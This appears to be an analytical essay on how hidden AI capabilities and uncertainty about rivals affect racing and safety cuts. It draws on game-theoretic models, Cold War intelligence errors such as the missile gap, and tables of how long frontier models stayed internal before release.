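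Between bitter rivals, either mistake at least doubles the risk. Between mild rivals, believing the race is nearly tied is the most dangerous, because the leader thinks it must cut its safety to 0.5 to stay ahead. If the leader overestimates its rival so much that it thinks it is at least 0.2 behind, its safety rises back to 0.8. A worst-case assumption can therefore be less dangerous than a smaller overestimate.

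The figures for a leader that thinks it is behind are the least certain. In this model, a developer that is sure to lose has no reason to prefer one safety level to another, because only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. The laggard's formula gives the level that keeps the true leader from slowing down further. If the mistaken leader instead gave up and took every precaution, a bitter rival would overtake it with a safety level of 0.06, and the risk would be 94%. At an enmity of 0.2, the mistaken leader would still win and the risk would be zero.

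### Competitors who give up

Discouragement is a serious problem for the worst-case argument. Emery-Xu and colleagues, citing Bimpikis and others, note that a competitor that learns it is far behind may drop out of the race, which lowers the risk. The further ahead it imagines its rival to be, the sooner it should drop out.

In a logistic contest function, a small gain in performance raises the chance of winning by m × P × (1 − P) per unit, where m is the decisiveness of the contest and P is the current chance of winning. The increase is greatest in a tie. With a decisiveness of 6, it is 1.5 per unit when the two sides are level and about 0.27 when one is behind by 0.5, so the laggard gets less than a fifth as much for the same effort. If a developer that is level with its rival assumes the worst case, that it is far behind, it might cut its spending rather than its safety tests.

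Hidden models may also discourage laggards by ruling out distillation, in which a laggard copies part of a released model's ability by training its own model on the released model's outputs. A laggard can't do this without access to the model.

Still, giving up is only attractive if losing is tolerable. A company can settle for second place, or sell cheaper models to customers who don't need the best one, but a state that expects the winner to dominate it has no such alternative. Discouragement therefore seems more likely among companies with modest ambitions than among hostile states, though it may also affect states that don't believe in an intelligence explosion.

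### Uncertainty as a reason to hold back

Uncertainty might instead make competitors cautious. A state that can't tell how far ahead its rival is can't be confident of winning a race, but it would still face the dangers of racing.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a version of this idea. Two states each decide whether to pause or to race towards artificial superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability in almost every field. A winner that has raced causes a catastrophe 15% of the time. The catastrophe is C times as bad as a safe victory is good. Unlike in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a catastrophe can be much worse than losing to a rival.

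Suppose the two states are equally capable and the winner takes everything. When σ, which measures technological uncertainty, is 0.1, Roussel and colleagues' formulas imply that both states will race if C is below about 1.6. If C is above about 8.9, each will pause even if the other races. Between those values, each wants to do whatever it expects the other to do. When σ rises to 0.2, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. Greater uncertainty thus makes a pause rational at much lower estimates of the danger.

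But σ measures how loosely a lead in capability is connected to winning, not uncertainty about who is ahead. In the equations it is the inverse of decisiveness, so the result agrees with the earlier finding that races are less dangerous when luck matters more. Roussel and colleagues only conjecture that uncertainty about relative capability would also make a moratorium more stable. They cite Armstrong and colleagues, whose results give that conjecture limited support, since hiding capabilities from rivals makes only some races in the older model safer.

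Hidden models also make the middle range of C harder to manage. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) calls this situation a trust dilemma, in which each state would prefer that both hold back and will race only if it thinks the other will. If a state can't see what its rival is training, it has less reason to trust a promise to pause. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could verify such a promise, because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. That seems doubtful for today's frontier developers, because a secret internal model may soon become a commercial product.

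Even if verification worked, it might not fully solve the problem. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race as a choice of when to deploy and finds that verifying research slows the race during development but makes its final "breakout" stage less stable.

### Stopping the rival instead

A competitor that believes its rival is about to win could also try to stop that rival. Katzke and Futerman argue that a state racing to superintelligence risks provoking a great-power war unless its adversaries don't understand what superintelligence would mean, don't know about the project, or think they can win the race themselves. They think a project on that scale would be almost impossible to keep secret.

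If they are right, uncertainty about hidden progress can sometimes prevent conflict. A state that thinks it can still win will keep racing, but one that assumes the worst may decide it can no longer win and turn to sabotage or war instead of racing faster. Katzke and Futerman suggest that an adversary might try a limited cyber or conventional attack on data centres or chip factories, hoping to avoid nuclear retaliation.

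In a model by Bas and Coe (2016), summarised by Emery-Xu and colleagues, a strong state receives unreliable signals about a weaker state's progress in arming itself. The strong state's estimate of how soon the weaker state will finish predicts preventive war better than the mere fact that the weaker state is arming. By analogy, rumours of a powerful hidden model may be less likely to provoke an attack than a credible report that the model will be decisive within six months.

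Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that states would attack. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not work, and China and the United States both have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would become much more likely if one side could see that the other's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion. Secrecy could prevent an attack by hiding an intelligence explosion, but a frightened rival could also believe one was happening when it wasn't.

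Some strategists would like states to deter each other from racing by threatening sabotage. This only works if states can see each other's progress. If a state can't tell when its rival has crossed the threshold for sabotage, it may strike too early or too late, and the rival can't be sure that staying below the threshold will protect it.

Even perfect knowledge of a rival's models would not remove the motive to attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) presents a game in which only the leading state knows whether it would use a decisive advantage to violate its rival's sovereignty. The leader tries to signal restraint so that the rival won't start a preventive conflict. Publishing test results wouldn't reveal the leader's intentions, which are the hidden information in this game.

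### What evidence would tell these apart

These accounts make different predictions about what a competitor does after receiving news about its rival.

| Account | News that the rival is far ahead | News that makes the highest estimates unlikely but not impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case rule | Speeds up if the top of the range rises | No change |
| Unequal losses | Prepares for a stronger rival | Prepares for a weaker rival |
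| Discouragement | Slows down or gives up | Returns to the race if it now seems winnable |
| Caution | Seeks a pause if it can't count on winning | Races if it is now confident of winning |
| Preventive action | Tries to stop the rival, if completion seems near | Less reason to attack |

A single launch or leak will rarely show why a competitor sped up, because news that a rival has a strong hidden model usually both raises the estimate of the model's capability and narrows the range of estimates. The competitor might be responding to either change. An experiment could separate these effects by giving all participants the same average estimate but varying the width of the range. Outside experiments, the best evidence would be private planning documents that set out a range and show which part of it the planners used. Budgets, launch dates and testing times from before and after the news would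 also help, if the competitor hadn't already planned the changes.

Public statements are weaker evidence, because a company that wants fewer rules or more government support has an interest in claiming that a rival may be secretly ahead, whether or not its own plans depend on this. Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying about a race with China comes from the technology industry, and that groups with inside information and something to gain have exaggerated foreign threats before. They also think that China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence, but might feel compelled to if Americans keep acting as though it were. If China sped up after American claims of a race, and its planners cited those claims as the reason, that would be good evidence of a spiral, but not if it sped up for reasons its planners had recorded earlier, such as economic growth.

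## Cold War and wartime cases of misjudged rivals

AI developers have published almost none of their private planning documents, but governments have declassified many from the Second World War and the Cold War. Historians can therefore compare what a state believed about a rival's hidden weapons with what the rival had, and see what the state built while it held that belief.

### The German bomb

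When the Second World War began, physicists in Britain and the United States feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Scientists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and Germany still had some of the world's best physicists, but nobody outside the country knew how far they had got. Emery-Xu and colleagues think this uncertainty partly explains why the United States put speed ahead of safety. American scientists began concealing their results around 1940, and by 1944 the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, had cost 0.4% of the country's GDP. The physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. The project's scientists calculated that this was improbable, but Teller and some colleagues stayed uneasy until the first test.

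Germany never came close to a bomb. In November 1944, an American intelligence mission following the Allied armies found papers in Strasbourg that showed how little the German project had achieved. The Manhattan Project carried on and tested its bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. Fear of a German bomb therefore explains why the Americans began the project much better than it explains why they finished it. By 1945 they were still at war with Japan and had already paid for most of the work. Albert Einstein, who had urged Roosevelt to take the possibility of a bomb seriously, said in 1947 that if he had known the Germans would fail, he "would have done nothing for the bomb".

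### The missing bombers

In the mid-1950s, American officials believed that the Soviet Union was building a large fleet of long-range bombers. They based this belief on the surprising number of new bombers they had seen at Moscow air displays and on guesses about what Soviet factories could produce. Their forecasts went into National Intelligence Estimates, which the CIA, the State Department and the armed services wrote together.

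*Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, written by the president's son, a White House aide, compares two of these estimates. In 1957, the agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would have 400 to 600 heavy bombers and tankers in 1960. The Army thought these figures too high, and the Navy preferred the low end. The Air Force, which flew America's own bombers, claimed that the Soviets would have that many bombers, not counting tankers. In 1958, the agencies cut the forecast to between 100 and 200. By August 1960, they put the Soviet total at about 135, according to *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, a declassified estimate published by the State Department's Office of the Historian.

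Congress had meanwhile voted extra money for American bombers. The error was corrected largely because U-2 spy planes, which began flying over the Soviet Union in 1956, did not find the expected bomber fleet.

This correction contributed to a bigger mistake. According to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), a review written in 1968, analysts presumed that the Soviet Union had cut back on bombers in favour of missiles, which gave them a reason to expect a large missile force.

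### How the missile gap opened

In August 1957, the Soviet Union announced the successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another. In October, it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Both achievements were real, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, exaggerated how many missiles the country was building. He boasted that Soviet factories were turning them out "like sausages", and in February 1959 he announced that mass production was under way. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, when his son asked why he exaggerated, Khrushchev replied that the number didn't matter much and that "the important thing was that Americans believed in our power".

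The American agencies knew a lot about the missile itself, because they could follow its test flights by radar and intercept its signals, but they knew almost nothing about how many missiles were ready to fire. In December 1957, they judged that the Soviet Union could have 500 operational ICBMs between mid-1960 and mid-1961. In August 1959, a panel of outside experts noticed that the Soviet Union had made only 25 test flights, when the panel had expected 30 to 40. According to a formerly secret history in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Bird and Bird's CIA collection on the missile gap, the panel then dropped the idea that the Soviet Union was running a crash programme. It still thought that there could be 400 to 500 missiles by late 1962.

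The table shows how many Soviet ICBMs on launchers the agencies expected at two dates. The February 1960 figures are from the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*. The August 1960 figures combine that month's estimate with *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The last forecasts are from the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). Bird and Bird give the June 1961 forecasts and the true numbers, which American analysts worked out later.

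| Date of estimate | Mid-1961, CIA or majority | Mid-1961, Air Force | Mid-1963, CIA or majority | Mid-1963, Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | 350–450 | 640 |
| August 1960 | 150 | 200 | 400 | 700 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | at least 120 | 150–300 | 550 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | about 50 | 75–125 | about 250 |
| True number | 4 | 4 | 91 | 91 |

The February 1960 forecast for mid-1961, only sixteen months away, was 35 to 50 times too high. The Army and Navy came closest. They first expected about 140 missiles, then cut this to 50, and by June 1961 thought there were only "a few".

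### Why the agencies disagreed

Not all the agencies started with the same evidence. The Air Force did not share its list of suspected launch sites until an interagency committee, led by an Air Force colonel, formally asked for it. The committee's experts then examined about 95 places and could confirm only one, the known test range.

Sharing the list didn't settle the argument, because the agencies interpreted the lack of launch sites differently. CIA estimators decided that a lack of firm evidence did not count as evidence that there were no sites. The Army's intelligence chief replied that much of the evidence was negative, and that dismissing it as insufficient led to unrealistic overestimates. The CIA's position was reasonable at first, since spy planes had photographed only a small part of the Soviet Union. It looks weaker by 1960, because the agency's own analysts had calculated that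 building the force they forecast would require up to 500,000 construction workers, and they had found no sign of construction on that scale.

The estimators had little to count, so they relied on judgments about Soviet intentions. In February 1960, they calculated how many missiles a Soviet planner would need to cripple American bomber bases, then asked how close to that number the Soviet Union would want to get. The Air Force's intelligence chief believed the Soviet leaders wanted "decisive military superiority", so he forecast 880 missiles on launchers by mid-1964. Most of his colleagues thought the Soviet Union wanted a strong deterrent and the ability to strike first if it thought an attack was coming.

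Howard Stoertz, the CIA estimator who wrote the 1968 review, recalled in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Howard Stoertz* (1986) that the services' figures did not diverge until later. At first, the agencies were estimating the earliest dates by which the Soviet Union could have 100 or 500 missiles. An agency's interests can more easily affect a judgement about what a rival will probably do than a calculation of what it could do.

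People may mistake an estimate of what a rival could do for a forecast of what it will do. According to Time's *What About the Missile Gap?*, Defense Secretary Neil McElroy told senators in early 1959 that the Soviet Union might have three times as many ICBMs as the United States in the early 1960s, though he stressed that the lead would be temporary. A year later, his successor, Thomas Gates, told Congress that the new figures were based on what the Soviet Union probably intended to do rather than what it could do. This change had largely eliminated the gap. Senators suspected that the administration had changed the measure to make its record look better, and they questioned the CIA's director about it for hours.

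Even an accurate count of the missiles would not have settled how much danger they posed. An internal CIA paper, *Some Animadversions Regarding the Matter of the 'Missile Gap'*, criticised those who saw extreme peril in the gap for giving too little attention to hard military facts and imagining an extremely unlikely international situation.

### How the gap closed

The United States could have found out sooner. President Eisenhower stopped U-2 flights over the Soviet Union for sixteen months at the height of the controversy, partly because he hoped for an arms control agreement and Soviet leaders were protesting the flights. On 1 May 1960, soon after he allowed them again, Soviet forces shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph two places where the Soviet Union was building launch sites.

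That August, the first successful flight of Corona, a secret American satellite programme, produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. Correcting the estimate still took a year, because early satellite pictures were blurry and the analysts had to show that there were no large missile forces anywhere, which is much harder than finding one. As coverage improved, one suspected site after another turned out to be only half built or not a missile site at all. In the spring of 1961, Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel who was spying for the United States and Britain, told them that Khrushchev was bluffing. The analysts took him seriously but did not think his word was enough.

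By September 1961, the agencies thought they had good coverage of more than half the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be, and they cut their estimate to 10–25 launchers. They attributed the low number to the first Soviet ICBM, which was powerful and reliable but very cumbersome. In about 1958, the Soviet leaders had apparently decided to build only a few and wait for a better model.

The satellites improved the forecasts as well as the count. In September 1961, the agencies expected 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963, and the true number was 91. The Air Force still dissented, expecting about 250.

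### How much the false estimate built

Emery-Xu and colleagues report that by the time the United States discovered it was wrong to think the Soviet Union was ahead, it had about 40 ICBMs and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the Americans had more than 1,000. In their account, Khrushchev was bluffing in the hope that the United States would give way if it thought it was far behind, but the Americans raced to catch up instead. That is less surprising if they thought the supposed Soviet lead was temporary, as McElroy did, and so had no reason to give up.

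The false estimate helps to explain the rush between 1957 and 1961. After the Soviet successes of 1957, the United States started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. But according to the CIA's review, the crisis was caused not by the estimates but by the shock of the Soviet test and Sputnik, which influenced the estimators as much as everyone else, and by the habit of publicly comparing forecasts of Soviet forces with American plans. The CIA had an obvious interest in this verdict, but its argument is plausible, since Americans would have seen a Soviet satellite overhead and heard Khrushchev's boasts even without the estimates.

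The estimate is a much weaker explanation for the size of the later force. At a meeting in November 1961, two months after the correction, officials set the number of American ICBMs at 1,200, according to an account on the military history site Weapons and Warfare. Carl Kaysen, a White House adviser, had asked whether the planned force was too large because it rested on an exaggerated estimate. He also feared that it would encourage the Soviet Union to build more, but his argument had little effect.

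Even the worst case in the corrected estimate would not have justified 1,200 American missiles. In September, the agencies thought that the Soviet Union might be able to add as many as 150 launchers a year from about 1963. If it started with 125 in mid-1963, it would have 425 by mid-1965, and the American plan was for nearly three times as many. The plan was much closer to the Air Force's June forecast of 1,150 Soviet launchers by mid-1965, but by September the Air Force had cut its figure for mid-1963 by more than half. American planners could no longer say that they were behind, though they may have wanted a large lead or feared what would happen after 1965.

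Service interests probably account for some of the difference. Higher estimates of the Soviet threat helped the Air Force argue for more missiles. They also helped the Democrats in the 1960 election, when John F. Kennedy repeatedly claimed that the United States was falling behind. The Arms Control Association argues that these two interests reinforced each other, and that Kennedy chose to believe the Air Force's figures over what Eisenhower's officials told him. Day's *Of myths and missiles* rejects the popular story that the facts were withheld from Kennedy until he became president. Because he had campaigned on the missile gap, he would presumably have found it awkward to cut the missile force sharply when the gap turned out not to exist.

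However, an estimate can be accurate even if it serves the interests of whoever made it. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, so their low estimates suited them too, but those estimates were the most accurate.

The strategist Wohlstetter (1974) disputed the idea of an arms race driven by American exaggeration. He pointed out that American spending on strategic forces fell steeply after the high years of 1956 to 1961. This is evidence against a spiral of ever-rising budgets, but it is consistent with the more limited claim that false fears about bombers and missiles helped keep spending high while those fears lasted. Missile numbers could also keep growing as total spending fell, because the total included bombers and air defences.

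Nobody can say what share of the build-up the false estimate caused. The estimate probably sped up the US build-up before 1961, but politics, the interests of the armed services and a desire for superiority probably had more influence on the final number of missiles.

### Rivals who were stronger than expected

Intelligence agencies also sometimes underestimate rivals. When the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most probable date for the test. About five months later, President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb. A state that underestimates its rival may therefore race hard once it learns the truth.

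After the missile gap, American intelligence agencies underestimated Soviet missile forces for a long time. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* says forecasts in the 1960s tended to be too low because the agencies didn't recognise how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or overtake American missile forces. Wohlstetter argued that the underestimates lasted far longer than the three years or so in which Americans expected a missile gap.

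The Soviet build-up might mean that Kaysen was right, and that the Americans had helped to create the large Soviet force they had once wrongly feared, which would be the kind of spiral the worst-case argument predicts. But the order of events doesn't prove this. In September 1961, American analysts believed that Soviet leaders already wanted several hundred ICBMs, so some of the build-up would probably have happened anyway.

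### Sputnik, South Africa and Soviet biology

A race can happen without secrecy. Before Sputnik, each superpower knew that the other had a satellite programme, but the Americans underestimated Soviet progress and Eisenhower gave their own programme low priority. Sputnik's launch removed any doubt about what the Soviet Union could do, and the United States began to hurry. Its first launch attempt failed in December 1957, and it put a satellite in orbit the following month. Emery-Xu and colleagues see this as an example of the danger of near ties. Many people later called DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese AI model released in 2025, a "Sputnik moment".

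Sputnik was only partly a case of openness, though. The launch showed that the Soviet Union had a powerful rocket but not how many it was building, and Americans guessed that number based on their fears. A public demonstration can make rivals more worried about what remains hidden.

South Africa worked on nuclear weapons in secret from 1971, and valued secrecy above speed or deterrence. It built its first bomb in 1979 and had six by 1990. (Emery-Xu and colleagues call the first one thermonuclear, but all six were simpler fission bombs.) The United States was suspicious because South Africa refused international inspections of its reactors, and the US stopped selling it nuclear fuel. No rival started a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that rivals did not know how far behind they were.

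South Africa's case is weaker evidence for secrecy than it looks, because its neighbours could not have built nuclear weapons quickly even if they had known everything, and the superpowers already had thousands. The programme was also only partly secret. In 1977, the Soviet Union spotted a test site in the Kalahari Desert and alerted the United States, and foreign pressure made South Africa abandon its planned test. The case shows that a hidden programme doesn't have to cause a race, but there may have been no country able to race against South Africa.

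The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that a country may race against a rival that has stopped. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, and three years later both countries signed a treaty banning them. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its own programme, partly in "closed cities" that most maps left out. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, Soviet biologists named the possibility that the United States would catch up as one reason for putting performance before safety. Anthrax leaked from a laboratory in Sverdlovsk in April 1979 and killed dozens of people. (Emery-Xu and colleagues give the year as 1982 and the deaths as more than 100.)

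It is hard to tell how many Soviet officials sincerely believed in a secret American biological weapons programme and how many found the belief convenient. Ken Alibek, one of the leaders of the Soviet programme, later wrote that he stopped believing in it only after he toured former American weapons sites in December 1991. Satellites could not have shown whether the American programme existed, because a laboratory that makes biological weapons can look much like one that makes vaccines.

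### What carries over to AI

A rival can estimate how much computing power an AI developer has from photographs of its data centres, power lines and cooling equipment, but photographs cannot show how capable its models are. American analysts had similar evidence about Soviet missile production, and it misled them. According to Bird and Bird, they based the low end of their February 1960 forecast on the output of one factory and the high end on two. The Soviet Union could have built that many missiles but chose to wait for a better one. Similarly, a developer with a huge data centre may be using it to serve customers, or may have spent months on a training run that failed.

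American agencies could measure how well a Soviet missile flew but could not count how many there were. With AI, by contrast, computing power is easier to estimate than performance, because a developer can test an internal model without anyone outside noticing. Quantity also matters less for AI models than it did for missiles. Four ICBMs could not do what 200 could, but a developer needs only one very capable model, which it can copy as often as its chips allow.

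AI developers reveal much more than the Soviet Union did. They sell their models, and their employees talk to reporters and move to other companies, so a mistake as large as the missile gap would probably not last four years. A mistake that lasts a few months could still do harm, because a developer can shorten its safety tests much faster than a state can build a missile force. A government project that never released anything would be more like the Soviet biological weapons programme, about which outsiders learned the most from defectors and visits.

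The Army's way of handling negative evidence is worth copying. A large Soviet missile force would have needed sites, workers and transport, so the failure to find them was a reason to lower the estimate. An AI developer with a decisive hidden model would probably also leave some traces, such as unusually fast improvements in its products, but it is hard to know how strong those traces should be. The CIA could compare Soviet missiles with American ones that contractors were already building, but no developer has yet had a decisive model that anyone could use for comparison.

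## How long models stay internal, and how far ahead they are

Nobody outside the companies can count their unreleased AI models, but developers have published enough dates to show roughly how long some models stayed internal. Anthropic has also published a few scores that show how far ahead two of them were.

The table gives dates for twelve models or pairs of models. "Missing" means no reliable date was available, and "by" means the model existed on that date but may be older.

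| Model | Training ended or internal use began | Developer first confirmed it | Restricted release | Public release | Release lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, largest version | Missing | 14 February 2019 | Missing | 5 November 2019 | At least 264 days |
| First Claude | Spring 2022 (trained) | Missing | Missing | March 2023 | About 9–12 months |
| GPT-4 | August 2022 (training ended) | March 2023 | Missing | March 2023 | About 7 months |
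| o3 | Missing | 20 December 2024 | Missing | 16 April 2025 | At least 117 days |
| OpenAI's Olympiad model | Missing | 19 July 2025 | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| GPT-5 | By 10 July 2025 | Missing | Missing | 7 August 2025 | At least 28 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | By 24 January 2026 | Missing | Missing | 5 February 2026 | At least 12 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 (internal use) | 26 March 2026 | 7 April 2026 | None | 42 days to restricted release |
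| Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Missing | 9 June 2026 | 9 June 2026 (Mythos 5) | 9 June 2026 (Fable 5) | Missing |
| Model 2 | By 15 July 2026 | 14 August 2026 | None | None planned | None to measure |
| GPT-6 Astra | By 7 August 2026 | By 7 August 2026 | 3 September 2026 | Soon after, exact date missing | At least 27 days to restricted release |
| Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Missing | 1 September 2026 | 1 September 2026 (Mythos 5.1) | 1 September 2026 (Fable 5.1) | Probably under 3 months |

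Only Mythos Preview has an exact starting date for internal use. Anthropic made an early version available internally on 24 February, after a 24-hour review to check that the model would not damage the company's own systems. Anthropic held this review, its first of the kind, because the model already looked very capable during training, so some employees must have been working with it before the 24th.

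The model also changed during those 42 days. According to Epoch AI, an early internal version of Mythos Preview was very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in cyber abilities, and the version that partners received in April was much stronger. If the version that staff started using in February was similar to the early one, Anthropic did not have the April model's hacking ability for the full six weeks. OpenAI also changed o3 between its December demonstration and its April 2025 release. A lag measured from the first version of a model therefore tends to overstate how long the finished model's abilities were hidden.

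The length of the lag also depends on which release is counted as its end. Mythos Preview never went on general sale. The first comparable model that anyone could use was Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but stricter safeguards. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as the most capable model it had trained. Measured by access, the lag was 42 days for a few partners and 105 days for everyone else. Anthropic launched other models in between, including Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May, which it said did not advance the frontier beyond its most capable model. A rival that followed only public launches would have seen regular progress but missed Anthropic's most capable one.

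When a developer doesn't say when internal use of a model began, the model's knowledge cutoff can sometimes limit the possible dates. Anthropic says the training data for Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 ends in June 2026. Training on that data cannot have finished before June, so the finished models were at most about three months old when they went on sale on 1 September. Staff could have used unfinished versions earlier.

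### Testers' access as a minimum

Outside testers can only receive a model that already exists, so the time from the date they receive it to its release is a minimum for how long it stayed internal. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects these dates from developers' and testers' public statements. An AI model did most of the research and a person only spot-checked the results, so individual entries could be wrong.

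| Model and launch | Outside tester | Time stated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Recruited experts | Recruitment began about 7 months before launch |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Recruited experts | About 2.5 months before launch (inferred) |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
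| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of work, four weeks from first access to launch |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

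These periods were much longer in 2022 and early 2024 than they have been since. This may be because developers now bring testers in later, not because they release their models sooner. Mythos Preview was in internal use for six weeks before its restricted release. If a tester had first received it a week before that release, the tester's date would have shown only that the lag was at least seven days.

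The entries for GPT-4 and GPT-4o also give the length of a whole testing programme, while the later ones give the length of one organisation's work. This explains part of the apparent drop from months to days. OpenAI began recruiting experts for GPT-4 in August 2022 but did not say how long each of them had access. The testing programme for GPT-4o began in early March 2024, and individual testers may have joined later.

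The short periods show that outsiders have little time to find out what a model can do before its launch. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks. Of the recent models in the list, only GPT-5 was available to a tester that long before launch. Before the launch of Opus 4.6, the safety organisation Apollo Research received one version on 24 January and another two days later. It decided not to give a formal assessment because developing the experiments it needed would have taken too long. A rival without access to the model would be even less likely to reach a conclusion in that time.

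Testers may also receive a version that differs from the released one, so published test results can mislead a rival. They may understate what the released model can do, as some tests of the early Mythos Preview did, or describe a version without safeguards that the public will never be able to use.

### Delays after the first launch

Public release dates can differ by country. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the research organisation GovAI, examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta did so most often, for about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK.

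These delays hide very little more from rival developers. The study measures them from the US release, so it excludes any time before that, and a European developer can often reach the model in another way. The longest delay for a top-ranked model was 71 days, for the web version of Claude 3 Opus in the EU, but developers there could use the model through Anthropic's API on the day of its US launch. The model ranked highest on the ECI was never delayed in the UK.

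The study tentatively attributes 56 of its 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation, especially data protection law. Nine had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power or a product that was not ready. Very few of the 68 look like attempts to hide how capable a model was.

The study records a change in how companies hold models back. Regional delays generally became less common over time, and between January and May 2026 there were none for publicly released models. In the same months, however, companies gave several models, including Mythos and a cybersecurity version of GPT-5.5, only to selected organisations. US export controls then led Anthropic to withdraw both Fable, which had been widely available, and the trusted-access version of Mythos. A public release can therefore be temporary, and the table of lags does not account for this.

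### Six weeks or seven months?

At a rate of 15 ECI points a year, models would improve by about 1.7 points in the 42 days that Mythos Preview was in internal use. Mythos Preview led Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best public model at the time, by roughly 8 points on Anthropic's version of the index, nearly five times that amount.

Estimates of the lead vary widely depending on what the model is compared with. Mythos Preview's eight-point lead over its developer's previous model equals about six months of progress at the average rate. *How good is Mythos?* compares it with publicly released models from any company and finds it a month or two ahead on average across many high-quality benchmarks. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of programming ability, the lead was about three months. In cybersecurity, *How good is Mythos?* finds it essentially tied with GPT-5.5 and at most a few weeks ahead of the usual pace,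 whereas Epoch AI put it about seven months ahead of the trend. Part of that disagreement may come from the two versions of the model, since Epoch AI says some early tests used the weaker one.

The comparison with every public model is usually the most useful one for a rival, because it can test and buy those models. The comparison with Opus 4.6 is a better measure of how fast Anthropic is progressing. A rival that read only about the 8-point jump might think it was half a year behind when its own latest model had already closed most of the gap.

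### Model 2

Anthropic's August 2026 report describes Model 2 as slightly more capable than Mythos 5 overall, though less capable in some areas, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic found it a "noticeable improvement on Mythos 5" for many internal tasks.

The report also gives scores on CoBench, an internal test of how well a model can stand in for Anthropic's researchers. Mowshowitz lists 62.8% for Model 2, 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Model 2's lead over Mythos 5 is much smaller on Anthropic's version of the ECI, at a reported 162.79 to 161.29. At 15 points a year, that 1.5-point difference equals about five weeks of progress.

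One possible reason for the mismatch is that the ECI averages over many abilities, while Model 2 may be unusually good at the work Anthropic needs done. Mowshowitz guesses that the company did not bother to give it a full set of general skills, so the index underrates it. That fits Anthropic's description of the model as better in some areas and worse in others.

The same improvement may also raise scores more on some tests than on others. If most tasks in a test are just beyond a model's ability, a slightly better model can solve many more of them and its score will jump. If a model already solves nearly all the tasks, even a large improvement will barely raise its score. Anthropic's most concrete tests have already reached that point, and an index that included many like them would understate the gap between a new model and the old one.

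But CoBench may be the less reliable of the two. Mythos Preview scored 4.5 percentage points higher on it than Mythos 5, though Anthropic called Mythos 5 its most capable model yet. Either the older model was better at research tasks, or the test has enough random variation to put models in the wrong order. In both cases, the score cannot be converted into months of progress, because it fell over the several months between those two models. The fairest measure of Model 2's lead on CoBench is probably its 8-point margin over the previous best score, rather than its 12.5-point margin over Mythos 5.

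The 1.5-point difference on the index is also imprecise, because Anthropic's scores have such wide error intervals that the error in comparing two models could easily be as large.

Mowshowitz presumes that Model 2 is several releases ahead for internal purposes. He bases this partly on Anthropic's statement that the improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, which was worth several releases. But that statement sets only an upper limit, so the improvement could be worth several releases or only a few weeks of progress. Anthropic's statements together put Model 2's general lead over Mythos 5 between very little and just under 8 points, or about six months. The only direct measurement is 1.5 points. Model 2's advantage may be greater on research tasks, which matter most to a rival who fears that AI is speeding up AI research. But the rival cannot run its own models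 on CoBench, so it can't tell whether they would score above or below 62.8%.

A model may also stay internal for a long time because its developer never intended to release it. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains many exploratory versions that it does not intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them. Model 1 was broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, and Anthropic did not expect to use it widely even inside the company. SiliconANGLE called both models successors to Mythos 5, which suggests that they were next in line for release, but if Anthropic's account is right, neither had a launch date to delay.

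### Information that is already old

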